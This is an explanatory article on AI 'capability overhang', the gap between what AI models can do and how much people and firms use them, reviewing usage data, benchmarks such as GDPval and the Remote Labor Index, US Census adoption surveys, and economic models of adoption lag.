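# Capability overhang: AI that outruns the economy's ability to absorb it, and the risk of sudden dislocation

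## What capability overhang means

Capability overhang is the gap between what existing artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do and what people use them for. The leading models of late 2026 can work through many steps of a software or research task with little supervision, yet many paying customers use them for questions and first drafts. Few dispute that this gap exists, but people disagree about how it will close. Some expect adoption to be slow, as it was with electricity. Others expect it to catch up so quickly that workers, institutions or lenders cannot adjust in time, a disruption usually called "dislocation".

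### From idle hardware to unused ability

The word "overhang" entered AI through an argument about unused computing power. Writers such as Hans Moravec and Ray Solomonoff had argued that, under Moore's law, computing power equal to a human brain's would be cheap by about 2040, that human-level AI would follow within 30 years, and that an intelligence explosion would follow that. Anders Sandberg and Carl Shulman asked what would happen if software were the bottleneck. They concluded, as Sandberg explained in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), that an early explosion is likely to be slower and more predictable than a late one. Hardware keeps getting cheaper while programmers search for the missing software, so whoever finds the software late can run it on far more machines.

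The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term "hardware overhang" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 27*, an online reading guide to the book, faster progress in hardware suggests a larger overhang when machine intelligence arrives, and so a faster intelligence explosion afterwards. *Hardware overhang* (2018), by the AI forecasting group AI Impacts, defines the term as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time the software is developed. In that case, as soon as one such system exists, there will probably be a great many. If the software is ready while hardware is still expensive, powerful systems will be rare and expensive at first.

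Better algorithms can also let existing machines do much more. *Computing Overhang*, a glossary entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, gives the example of a production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000, and better algorithms for the remaining factor of 43,000.

Some people who worried about AI argued from this that developers should advance quickly, so that the smartest systems would always need most of the world's computers and no single breakthrough could suddenly make it possible to run thousands of them. Change would then come gradually and leave time to adapt. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, describes this argument and rejects it on the ground that nobody is close to knowing how to make such systems safe.

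Another objection, from *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, disputes the premise that researchers would develop a promising design for years on primitive hardware and scale it up only at the end, because doing so would "leave money on the table." Similarly, if unused AI capability is worth so much, why has nobody put it to use? Part of the answer comes from the history of other technologies, which Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts later searched for overhangs.

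As language models grew, the term came to refer to a model's undiscovered abilities rather than to hardware. In March 2023, the week OpenAI announced GPT-4, former OpenAI employee Jack Clark (2023) wrote in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 321* that GPT-4 had a capability overhang, as GPT-3 had before it. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor the companies deploying the model knew everything it could do. People would find out over months and years through "a process of collective discovery", and the existing applications were "the comparatively dumb ones". This was partly a warning, since the undiscovered abilities would include ways of doing harm.

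By January 2026 the phrase had taken on a commercial meaning. In *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), OpenAI defined it as the gap between what AI tools can do and what typical users do with them. As a rough measure, it reported that its heavy users draw on seven times as much of the models' reasoning as typical users. The definition covers abilities that are already known and on sale. To close the gap, OpenAI proposes wider access and more "agency", meaning the ability and incentive to put AI to work. The definition is useful, but OpenAI sells the access it recommends, and the paper also promotes a programme of partnerships with governments, which is a reason to be wary of its urgency.

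### Four gaps under one name

Clark and OpenAI were describing different things, and people who write about overhang switch between the two meanings. *AI Is an Assistant, Not a Replacement*, a newsletter by a Wall Street Journal columnist, claims there is a huge overhang of "undiscovered abilities" and then describes a gap between what AI can already do and what most people do with it. Its example is a method that users of the programming tool Claude Code found for producing finished programs without human intervention. The ability was undiscovered until those users found it, after which nearly everyone else was still not using it.

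Undiscovered abilities are the hardest to estimate, because an ability nobody has seen leaves no record. Researchers call the work of drawing them out elicitation. It includes better prompts, further training, and scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and memory. The gap between what models can do and what people have seen them do may have narrowed since GPT-4, because developers now train models by rewarding success on programming and other checkable tasks. This training brings out many abilities that users once had to draw out themselves. More abilities may remain undiscovered in messier work, where success is hard to check. *The Overhang* (Mollick, 2026) gives a borderline example. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who studies innovation, asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for a book trailer, and the model built an animated scene in Blender, a 3D modelling program. Mollick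 had not known it could operate Blender, though others may well have.

If they did, the ability is one that people know about but few use. OpenAI has this gap in mind, and Mollick defines the overhang similarly, as the difference between what the models can do and what almost anyone is doing with them. A single user can narrow this gap by learning what the tool is for, without getting permission or changing how an organisation runs.

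Firms add another difficulty, because employees can become skilled with AI before the firm changes its processes. Executives at a manufacturer, a software firm, a consultancy and a bank all told Mollick (2026, *The Organizational AI Gap*) that a few teams of two or three people had become ten to a hundred times more productive than a year earlier, but that no company-wide boom had followed. Mollick points out that if a firm gives each of its 10,000 employees a powerful AI, all it gets is 10,000 separate accounts. The multiples are impressions from conversations and too unreliable for forecasting, but the contrast between team and company would be interesting even if it were a tenth as large.

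The remaining gap comes after adoption, when the capability is in use but workers or institutions have not adjusted to it. For example, people who lost work to it may not have found other work, or an office with staff for a hundred applications a week may receive a thousand. Mollick's executives describe a mild case inside their own companies, where the tiny teams intrude on the work of legal, marketing and sales departments and cause infighting over how to coordinate.

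Progress on the other gaps makes this one worse. When people discover an ability, learn to use it or build it into a firm, they bring use closer to capability, but they also add to what everyone else must adjust to. Strictly speaking, capability overhang is only the distance between capability and use. A large overhang may do no harm for years, apart from the benefits people forgo, but it causes trouble if it shrinks quickly.

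### What the claim adds to an S-shaped curve

Slow uptake is normal for a new technology. Economists describe diffusion, the spread of adoption through an economy, with a curve in the shape of an S: the share of users rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. The simplest model makes the pace of new adoption proportional both to the share A who already use the technology, from whom others learn of it, and to the share 1 − A who do not:

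dA/dt = kA(1 − A)

Adoption starts slowly because there are few users to copy, and ends slowly because few non-users are left. It is fastest at the halfway mark, where the pace is k/4. If going from 10% to 90% takes ten years, k is about 0.44 a year, and adoption peaks at about 11 percentage points a year. The same shape also appears without learning from neighbours, when firms differ in how much they stand to gain and a falling price makes adoption worthwhile for one firm after another.

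A steep middle stretch in the adoption curve can therefore occur without an overhang. The overhang claim adds that unused capability accumulates. The textbook curve describes a technology that stays the same while more people adopt it, but AI systems keep improving while firms hesitate, so a firm that starts late takes up several years of improvement at once. Sandberg and Shulman's argument about software is similar: the later the software arrives, the more hardware is available to run it. The overhang claim also allows for the possibility that people put the accumulated capability to use faster than society adjusts.

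Both additions depend on the stock being usable. A model may pass a test of contract review and still be of little use to a law firm that needs two years to organize its files. That firm has an overhang by OpenAI's definition, but it cannot use that capability quickly.

### The arithmetic of a lag

A toy calculation shows how much turns on the lag, the time between a capability becoming available and its being in ordinary use. The numbers are an illustration and not an estimate. Let F be an index of the frontier, the best performance available from any AI system at a given date, and suppose that it doubles every seven months, the pace OpenAI gives for the length of tasks that AI can perform. Let use, U, equal the frontier of L months earlier:

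U(t) = F(t − L)

With a lag of 24 months, use stands at 2^(−24/7) of the frontier, or about 9%. As long as the lag is constant, use and the frontier grow at the same rate, so the share stays at 9% but the absolute gap widens. If the frontier starts at 100, use is 9 and the gap is 91. A year later the frontier is at 328, use is at 30 and the gap is 298. The overhang can therefore widen, as OpenAI observes, even if use grows steadily and nothing changes suddenly.

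For use to outgrow the frontier, the lag has to fall. If the frontier grows at a continuous rate g, differentiating the logarithm of U gives the growth rate of use:

g × (1 − dL/dt)

Here dL/dt is the rate at which the lag changes. When the lag is constant, this term is zero and use grows at g. When the lag shrinks by one month every month, use grows at 2g. At that rate, the lag falls from 24 months to 12 in a year, and use rises about 11-fold, compared with about 3.3-fold if the lag had stayed constant.

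| Lag over one year | Growth in use | Use as a share of the frontier at year's end |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 24 to 36 months | None | 3% |
| Stays at 24 months | 3.3-fold | 9% |
| Falls from 24 to 12 months | 11-fold | 30% |
| Falls from 24 months to zero | 35-fold | 100% |

The burst ends when the lag reaches zero, because no unused capability is left to draw on and use can grow only as fast as the frontier. The burst's possible size depends heavily on the doubling time. If the frontier doubled every four months, the same 24-month lag would leave use below 2% of the frontier, and closing it would multiply use by 64 on top of the frontier's own growth.

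This index does not measure economic value. An office that hands AI tasks eleven times as long does not produce eleven times as much or lay off eleven times as many people. The lag also varies across the economy. A programmer may use a new model the day it is released, while a hospital still has no approved way to use last year's.

### Inevitable change or abrupt dislocation

People use "overhang" for two claims of very different strength. Mollick's, from June 2026, is that existing models already make large change inevitable, over five years or more. In September Mollick wrote that two models then on sale, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1, could transform large parts of the economy without any further progress. The essay's evidence is a handful of demonstrations. In one, a model turned Zork, a text-only adventure game from 1977, into a 3D game. In another, a model reconstructed Umberto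 Eco's library from videos, photographs and catalogues, placing the 5,000 or so books it could identify among 27,000 shelf slots. Mollick estimates that such a project would take weeks of human labour, and adds that choosing the task and spotting the model's mistakes required someone who knew the subject. Such demonstrations are decent evidence that unused capability exists, but not of how fast people will use it.

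The stronger claim is that use will catch up abruptly and cause dislocation. A Carnegie Endowment paper on AI and labour describes one such prediction, that advanced systems could serve as "drop-in remote workers" and upend work across many sectors. The paper attributes the sharp divergence among forecasts to several unknowns, including how quickly AI will spread and how well firms and workers can adapt. A drop-in worker would be a new capability rather than an existing one that had gone unused. It is still relevant to the overhang because a system that fits into a job as a new employee does would let firms skip much of the reorganisation that now delays use.

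Mollick's claim can be true even if the stronger one is false. In five years, some workers can retrain or retire, and a legislature can pass some laws. A large stock of unused capability causes dislocation only if the lag also falls fast and the resulting flow of displaced workers, or of cases before a court or agency, exceeds what the labour market or the institution can handle in the same period.

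AI companies are building consulting arms to deploy their own products. Fortune (2026) quotes Mollick calling this "weird" because models good enough to destroy all white-collar jobs ought to be able to help with the installation. The hiring of consultants is evidence that current models still need human help to deploy. It also means that the companies with the most to gain from a shorter deployment lag are now paying people to shorten it.

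## How large the gap between capability and use is

To measure capability overhang directly, a researcher would take a set of tasks, test which ones AI can do well enough to be useful, and count how often people use AI for them. Published figures mostly cover one part of this. Some come from comparing heavy users with typical ones, some from testing models without looking at users, and others from counting users without measuring how much they use AI. The figures therefore differ widely and can't simply be averaged.

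### Heavy users and typical users

OpenAI reported in January 2026 that a heavy user of ChatGPT Plus, at the 95th percentile, used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the typical (median) user. Both pay about $20 a month for the same models. Reasoning tokens are the pieces of text that a model produces while it works through a problem before answering. Per message the ratio was almost three, so heavy users ask for harder work and also send more than twice as many messages. OpenAI's own employees averaged 15 times as many reasoning tokens as the median subscriber, not counting their use of Codex, the company's programming tool.

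OpenAI calls this ratio an imperfect proxy, since the models can do more than heavy users ask of them. If everyone doubled their use, the overhang would shrink but the ratio would stay at seven. Some people also have more problems that call for long reasoning. A physicist checking derivations will use more tokens than someone writing invitations, even if both get everything they need from the model.

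Such a ratio proves little, because it can stay large even where nobody lacks access or skill. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reported that the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that some used as much as $23,000. These researchers know the models as well as anyone and do not pay the bill themselves, yet the heaviest users consume about ten times as much as the median.

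People with ample access and suitable work can evidently put far more AI to use than a typical subscriber does. At $2,400 a day, OpenAI researchers' use comes to $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI counted 3.1 workdays of effort by agents (AI systems that carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision) for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. Luke Emberson of the research group Epoch AI estimated, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, that the researchers' use had recently been growing at that rate. But a clinic or a court could not match this level of use, because AI research suits agents unusually well, with much of it consisting of writing code and running experiments on computers.

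Tokens also measure effort rather than value, since failed attempts use them too. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). OpenAI, which sells the tokens, describes its usage-based pricing as a way to let customers "spend more as they find more value".

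The January report has only weak evidence that heavier use of AI brings greater benefits. The evidence comes mainly from a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies, in which those who used more advanced features reported saving more time. People whose jobs suit AI would both use it more and save more time with it, so the correlation does not show how much a typical user would gain by using AI the same way.

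In *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026), George Osborne, who heads OpenAI's programme for governments, used the same data to warn that some countries may fall behind in ways that are hard to reverse. Subscribers in the leading countries use three times as much reasoning as those in the lagging ones, but the highest averages are in Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam. OpenAI points out that $20 a month is a larger share of income in poorer countries, so the people who pay it there may be unusually keen. The averages cover only subscribers, so they are weak evidence about national economies.

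OpenAI reports that 19% of monthly active users of ChatGPT Enterprise, its paid version for companies, had never used data analysis, 14% had never used the reasoning models and 12% had never used search. These users had access to capabilities they had never tried, although some may have had no data to analyse. Most users had tried each feature at least once, but the figures don't show how many use it regularly.

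### Feasible tasks and observed tasks

A 2026 Anthropic report on AI and the labour market compares tasks instead of people. It comes closest to measuring the overhang directly, because its figures for capability and use refer to the same list of tasks. According to the report, 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations are feasible for AI, while Anthropic's model Claude actually covers 33%. In office and administrative work, 90% are feasible.

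The list comes from O*NET, a US database of the tasks that make up about 800 occupations. For feasibility, Anthropic took ratings from a 2023 study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who gave each task a score, β:

- β = 1 if a language model alone could make the task at least twice as fast
- β = 0.5 if that would also take extra software built on the model
- β = 0 otherwise

Anthropic averaged these scores, giving more weight to tasks that take up more of a worker's time and to occupations that employ more people. "Feasible" therefore means that a person could work twice as fast with the model's help, not that the model could do the task alone. One task with the top score is authorizing drug refills and giving pharmacies prescription information. Anthropic had not seen Claude do it, but considered the score correct. A model could presumably speed up the paperwork, but someone with the legal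 power to authorize the refill would still have to approve it. The ratings also reflect the language models of early 2023, and today's can do much more.

The observed share also depends on how Anthropic counts use. Anthropic treats a feasible task as covered once enough work-related Claude traffic involves it. Fully automated use gets full weight, and use in which a person works with the model gets half. If programmers and mathematicians used Claude for every feasible task but always worked alongside it, their score would be only about 50%. So part of the gap between 33% and 94% reflects how people use the model rather than whether they use it. The observed share is also too low because Anthropic cannot see what people do with ChatGPT or Gemini.

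The counting rule can also overstate use. A task counts as covered when enough traffic involves it, even if most people who do that task never use Claude. Computer programmers have the highest coverage of any occupation, at 75%, but the share of their work that passes through AI is probably smaller.

Anthropic found that the 2023 raters had considered 97% of the tasks it observed feasible. This mildly supports the ratings, since people seldom use Claude for tasks the raters had ruled out, but it does not show that Claude can do the tasks that were rated feasible and go unused. Anthropic suggests that use may fall short because of legal constraints, software requirements, the need for human checking, or the limits of the models themselves. Where a model cannot do a task well enough in practice, the rating was mistaken and the gap is not an overhang.

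### Tests on paid work

Testing models on real work helps to separate these cases. In GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, models attempt 1,320 tasks from 44 mainly digital occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and the models produce documents, spreadsheets, presentations and similar files. According to Epoch AI, an expert in the field reads the task and ranks two unlabelled results, one by a model and one by a professional. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2, its leading model at the start of 2026, reached the professionals' level on about 70% of the tasks.

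Newer models do better, but it is hard to say by how much. The independent tester Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval, in which Claude Opus 5.5 leads with a rating of 1866, ahead of models at 1857 and 1856. The ratings work like chess ratings, where a 400-point lead usually means odds of ten to one. A ten-point lead means winning about 51% of direct comparisons. Because the ratings only compare models with each other, they can't be used to update the 70% figure, which compares a model with people.

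Appearance may also sway the graders. In The Decoder's breakdown of early results by file type, GPT-5 scored much higher on spreadsheets and other structured or visual formats than on plain text. The Decoder suspects that graders reward neat formatting even when the content is no better. If so, GDPval somewhat overstates how useful the models' work would be to someone who has to rely on it.

Models do far worse on whole projects. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers and other professionals had already completed. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Each agent got the client's brief and input files, and it passed if trained evaluators judged its work at least as good as the professional's and acceptable to a reasonable client as the commissioned work. The best agent at the time passed on 2.5%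 of projects.

By July 2026 the best result was 15.8%, or about 38 of 240 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. It came from Anthropic's Fable 5, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. With a sample of that size, the margin of error from chance alone is nearly five percentage points either way. Anthropic has since released newer versions of Fable, which may well score higher.

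Some of the rise came from test setups that drew out more of what the models could do. For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a separate critic agent. The critic reviewed the work as a demanding client would, until it approved the work or the budget of $50 a project ($150 for Fable 5) ran out. Earlier models ran with weaker setups, so their scores probably understated what they could do.

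Models match experts on 70% of tasks in GDPval but complete 16% of projects in the Remote Labor Index, and much of this difference comes from the mix of work. The Remote Labor Index's freelance projects include 3D modelling, architecture, video and audio, which require skill with graphical software, and agents are still weak at that. The two tests also judge success differently. GDPval's graders do not know which result is the human's, and a tie counts as a success in the 70%. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index use the professional's product as the reference and ask whether a client would take the AI's version instead.

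Another possible explanation, that a project can fail at any step, does not fit the Center for AI Safety's finding that success rates stay flat or rise slightly as the human working time increases. A model that got each part right 83% of the time would complete only about 16% of projects with ten independent parts, and it should complete even fewer of the longer ones. Models cannot reliably transcribe music, which is quick for a skilled person, but they finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. The seven-month doubling in the length of tasks that AI can perform is therefore a poor guide to how soon it will be able to take over freelance work.

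The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI judge. The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order but scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9% and Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, more than double their true scores. A careless judge could miss flaws like the one in GPT-5.5's bathroom redesign. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and untextured, as a client would have seen on opening the file. High scores from automated grading are therefore suspect, especially for visual work.

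Both tests leave out much of the work people do in a day. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require dealing with other people, physical labour, or results that take time to judge, such as a website's search ranking. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on such tests to go along with real usefulness, but point out that the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained. An AI could therefore get a perfect score without being able to do a whole job.

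Epoch AI tested models on tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, where a model has to gather the context itself. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average against a grading rubric. This does not mean that 65% of the outputs were usable. It still suggests that existing models could contribute to a large part of such work, even though few whole jobs could be handed over to them.

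In these results, the overhang looks large when AI helps a skilled worker who checks its output, because the models can do much more than most people ask of them. It looks small when AI is meant to replace a freelancer. The best model in July failed on about five projects in six, so a firm that declined to use it for those projects left no usable capability unused. Software may be an exception, because coding is among the agents' strengths and the Remote Labor Index excludes back-end development, which its evaluators could not easily judge.

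### How many firms and people use AI

Use is easier to observe than capability. The most regular source of data on use is the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which asks about 200,000 businesses every two weeks whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. The Bureau has changed the question twice, and the wording greatly affects the results.

| Date | What the Census Bureau asked about | Share of firms using AI |
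|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | AI in producing goods or services | 3.7% |
| Late 2025 | The same | About 10% |
| Mid-November 2025 | AI in any business function | 17.3% |
| Early October 2026 | The same | 24.6% |
| 1 November 2026 | "Super Intelligence" in any business function | 25.0% |

The earlier figures come from *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026), and the later ones from the Census data in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Broader survey wording in November 2025 raised reported AI use by about seven percentage points at once, as much as the next eleven months of growth. The October 2026 wording change had little effect by comparison. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) explains that an executive order made the Bureau replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", but firms can still see in the survey what the term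 used to be.

The series is consistent between the two changes and shows steady growth. Fitting the simple S-curve to the rise from 17.3% to 24.6% gives a k of about 0.5 a year. At that pace, half of all firms would be using AI around the end of 2028, and going from 10% to 90% of firms would take almost nine years, which few people would call sudden. The fit assumes that k stays constant and that every firm will eventually adopt AI, neither of which is certain.

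So far firms have also predicted their own adoption well. A Federal Reserve (2026) note found that use in mid-2025 matched what firms had planned at the start of that year. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 20% and 23% of firms surveyed from December to May expected to be using AI within six months. At the end of June, 21.7% of firms were using it.

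An average over firms gives every firm equal weight, regardless of size. In early October 2026, recent AI use averaged about 41% among firms with 250 or more employees and 23% among those with fewer than five, by Willison's calculation from the Census data. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a 2026 study using a special supplement to the same survey, found that the 18% of firms using AI around the turn of the year accounted for 32% of employment. The 32% includes all of a firm's employees even if only one department uses AI, so it does not measure the share of workers who use AI.

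In the supplement, 57% of firms that used AI did so in three or fewer business functions. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia and found much wider use, with 69% of firms actively using AI. Yet the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, less than 4% of a 40-hour week. Executives are not typical workers, and time spent using AI understates the heaviest use, because an agent can work for hours after a few minutes of instruction. Even so, this is strikingly little time given such wide adoption.

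Among the general population, use has spread faster still. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts adoption of generative AI at close to 53% within three years of reaching the mass market, higher than for the personal computer or the internet at the same stage. The comparison favors AI because an early personal computer was a considerable purchase for a household, whereas anyone with a phone can try a chatbot for free. The figure shows that access is no longer much of an obstacle, but someone who asks for a recipe once a month may count the same as a programmer who runs agents all day.

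### What AI revenue can show

Spending should reflect depth of use better than a yes-or-no question does, since customers who use AI more tend to pay more. Stanford HAI reports that revenue at the leading AI companies grew at historically fast rates in 2025. This is decent evidence that use is deepening somewhere, because firms seldom keep paying for tools they don't use.

AI revenue does not measure how widely AI is used. An outside customer who used as much AI as OpenAI's median researcher, and paid list prices, would bring in about $600,000 a year. A ChatGPT Plus subscriber brings in $240 a year, so one such customer would bring in as much as 2,500 subscribers. A few thousand software teams could therefore raise AI revenue sharply while most offices worked the same way as before.

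Falling prices also make revenue understate growth in use. If the price of a given piece of AI work halves and customers buy three times as much, use triples but revenue rises by only half. Sales figures also leave out free use, which may be worth a lot. Stanford HAI estimates that the US consumer surplus from generative AI, the value users get beyond what they pay, had reached $172 billion a year by early 2026.

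### Which parts of the gap are well measured

The number of firms that use AI at all is well measured, at least in the United States, but how much they use it is not. OpenAI and Anthropic each have data only on their own customers, and surveys have barely begun to cover hours or tasks. Capability is measured well for self-contained digital tasks but poorly for work that depends on other people or on knowledge inside a firm. It is fair to conclude that a large overhang exists in assistance to office workers and programmers, but any single number for its size, including 7 times or 61 percentage points, depends mostly on the method used to calculate it.

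A firm that moves from a few chatbot accounts to agents in every department answers yes to the Census Bureau's question about AI use both before and after. If use catches up with capability quickly enough to cause sudden dislocation, much of the change could happen inside firms that already count as users, and the best-measured series on AI use would hardly move.

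## Why firms use less than AI systems can do

A firm that leaves an AI capability unused may be missing an opportunity, or it may have worked out that the capability isn't worth the trouble. One test is whether using the capability would be profitable at today's costs and under today's rules. If it would not, the overhang is smaller than it looks. The main explanations for the lag differ considerably on whether unused capabilities would pass this test.

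### Spending that comes before the payoff

Access to a model is often the cheapest part of using it. A firm may also have to redesign its processes, retrain staff, clean its data and write software. Economists call this spending complementary investment. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) explain how it can make a valuable technology look worthless for years.

Their explanation is that statisticians count a new machine as an investment, and so as part of the economy's output, but mostly don't count a reorganised department or a retrained workforce. Productivity is output divided by inputs. The hours employees spend reorganising still count as inputs, so productivity appears to fall. Once the new processes work, the firm produces more from the same counted inputs, and productivity appears to rise by more than it really has. Plotted over time, the error dips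 and then climbs, roughly like a letter J.

Suppose a firm uses inputs worth 100 a year to make goods worth 100. For two years, it moves a tenth of its staff and equipment to rebuilding its order handling around AI. From the third year, all staff and equipment are back on ordinary work, and the new processes add 4 a year to output.

| Year | Counted inputs | Goods produced | Uncounted processes built | Measured productivity |
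|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 100 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 100 | 90 | 10 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 100 | 90 | 10 | 0.90 |
| 3 onwards | 100 | 104 | 0 | 1.04 |

In each of the first two years, the firm still produced 100, but 10 of that was new processes that nobody recorded. The later output of 104 comes from 100 of recorded inputs plus the use of those processes, an unrecorded asset that cost 20 to build. If that use is worth 4 a year, true productivity never changed, and the firm doesn't recover its 20 until the end of year seven.

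Brynjolfsson and his co-authors derive a similar result for growth rates. With one kind of capital, it comes to:

true growth − measured growth = (m − 1) × s × (g_I − g_K)

Here m is the value of the capital, counted and uncounted, that a firm gains per dollar of counted investment, and s is counted investment as a share of output. The growth rates of investment and the capital stock are g_I and g_K. If each dollar of counted investment comes with two dollars of uncounted capital, m is 3. With AI investment at 1% of output and growing by 40% a year, while the stock grows by 15%, official figures would understate productivity growth by 0.5 percentage points. If investment growth later slowed to 5% while the stock still grew by 15%, official figures would overstate productivity growth by 0.2 percentage points.

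Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate m from share prices. If investors value a firm at more than its recorded assets, the difference may reflect unrecorded ones. Earlier research of this kind found up to $12 of market value for each dollar of computer capital, with a standard error of about $4. Allowing for unrecorded assets, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put US productivity at the end of 2017 at 15.9% above the official level. But share prices can also be high because a firm faces little competition or because investors are too optimistic, so the method may well overstate unrecorded investment.

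For the firm in the table, the AI capability would not pay for itself this year or next, though it might over ten years. That makes it a usable overhang, but using it takes time as well as money. Microsoft, for example, put product development teams through a three-week programme with coaches and protected time, during which learning to work differently with AI took priority over delivering the feature they had been building. Three weeks is about 6% of a working year, and the coaches are an additional expense.

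The J-curve is easy to misuse as an excuse for low productivity. A firm that wastes a tenth of its effort on a useless project would have the same measured productivity in years one and two as the firm in the table, so a dip in productivity is consistent with a later payoff but isn't evidence of one.

### Fitting a system to one firm's work

Much of the cost can come from adapting a general system to one firm's particular tasks. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* sets out a model that compares this cost with the wages a firm would save. It covers computer vision, software that interprets images, because researchers understand its costs better than those of language models. In simplified form, a firm automates a task if

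N × w × s > C

where N is the number of workers who do the task, w is the annual pay of each, s is the share of their work that the task takes up, and C is the annual cost of a system that does it equally accurately.

A small bakery, for example, might employ five bakers at $48,000 a year each, who check their ingredients by eye. Checking food quality makes up about 6% of a baker's work, so an AI system that did it could save the bakery about $14,000 a year. The system would cost far more than that. But most of the cost is in building it and hardly depends on how many bakers' checks it replaces, so a large industrial bakery may save money. If the system cost $100,000 a year, it would pay for itself at a bakery with at least 35 bakers.

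To apply the model to the whole US economy, the researchers identified 414 tasks that computer vision could take over. They asked people who do these tasks how accurate a system would have to be, and estimated the cost of reaching that accuracy. About 36% of jobs in non-farm businesses included at least one such task, but only 8% included one that was worth automating. Measured by pay, 23% of the work on vision tasks was worth automating. Firms would have lost money at the time by automating the other 77% of this apparent overhang.

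Larger firms can justify automating more of their vision work, but a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of it, and even one with more than a million would leave the last 15% to people. The amount worth spending on a system ranges from less than $1,000 for some tasks to at least $100 million for others, and Brookings finds that costs must fall exponentially for the share worth automating to rise linearly. If costs fell by a constant percentage each year, adoption would therefore grow steadily rather than suddenly.

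Selling one system to a whole industry could make a bigger difference. If providers did this at competitive prices, automation would be cost-effective for up to 88% of vision work, although this estimate leaves out sales and administrative costs. A small bakery would no longer need 35 bakers to justify the cost of a system, because it would share that cost with other bakeries.

Brookings concludes that most of the job losses from computer vision would be gradual. Under a wide range of assumptions, once firms have automated the work that is already profitable to automate, further automation would destroy fewer jobs each year than the economy already loses through normal turnover. But this comparison excludes the initial wave of automation, in which Brookings expects significant disruption. The later losses might also come on top of normal turnover instead of replacing part of it.

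We can also infer little about office work in late 2026 from the 23% figure. Language models are already close to the industry-wide case, since one model serves millions of customers and a firm can often adapt it with written instructions instead of training a new system. A general model that can analyze photographs might cost the bakery $240 a year. But a baker who can judge flour at a glance would lose time by photographing it, even if the model were always right.

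For language models, the last mile is more a matter of writing down how a firm does things. Microsoft describes "skills", which are sets of directions for an AI system on where the data is, which standards apply and how to format the result. Without them, users have to explain all this every time. Someone has to write the directions, keep them up to date and distribute them. That is probably much cheaper than building a vision system, but it may still not be worth doing for a process that three people carry out twice a year.

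### Steps that AI cannot do

Even a cheap system that works well may add little to output if it speeds up a step that isn't the bottleneck. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* gives the example of a cotton business whose packaging machine is already running at its limit. Automating the weaving would save money on weavers, but the business could not sell any more cloth.

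In an office, the limiting step might be a signature, a meeting with a client or a laboratory test. If AI makes 90% of a job instantaneous, and the worker can spend all the freed time on the rest, output can rise tenfold. But if the remaining 10% includes a committee that approves five proposals a month, output stays at five a month. This could explain why the executives who spoke to Mollick had seen a few teams become many times more productive without a company-wide boom.

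In such cases, the capability mostly saves time rather than adding output. The saving may be small because earlier technologies had already made many of these steps quick. Search engines and templates, for example, had removed much of the drudgery from some office tasks before language models arrived.

Removing one bottleneck can also make it worthwhile to remove others. The economist Joshua Gans analyzes this in *The Last Ten Per Cent* (2026) using the O-ring model, in which a product's quality depends on every essential step. Suppose that production has five steps, each succeeding 90% of the time, and that a flawless result is worth 1. The expected value is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 0.59. A tool that makes one step perfect raises this to 0.66, a gain of just under 0.07. If the tool costs 0.08, a firm that tries it will correctly decide that it doesn't pay.

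Tools for all five steps would cost 0.40 and raise the value from 0.59 to 1, a gain of 0.41. The firm should buy all of them or none. Gans expects adoption to be "lumpy" for this reason, with firms taking up packages of tools instead of automating one task after another. A pilot project that tests a single tool could mislead a firm about what a complete redesign would achieve. In this case the overhang is larger than a task-by-task calculation suggests, and it may shrink in large jumps.

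The same logic can make the remaining workers more valuable. A lawyer who no longer reviews documents can give more attention to strategy, and if strategy decides whether the client wins, the whole service improves. Firms then have a reason to use AI heavily without automating the whole job. Even if AI could do half the tasks in each of two occupations, its effects on them may differ greatly, depending on whether the remaining tasks include a step that limits the rest of the work.

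### Checking, liability and permission

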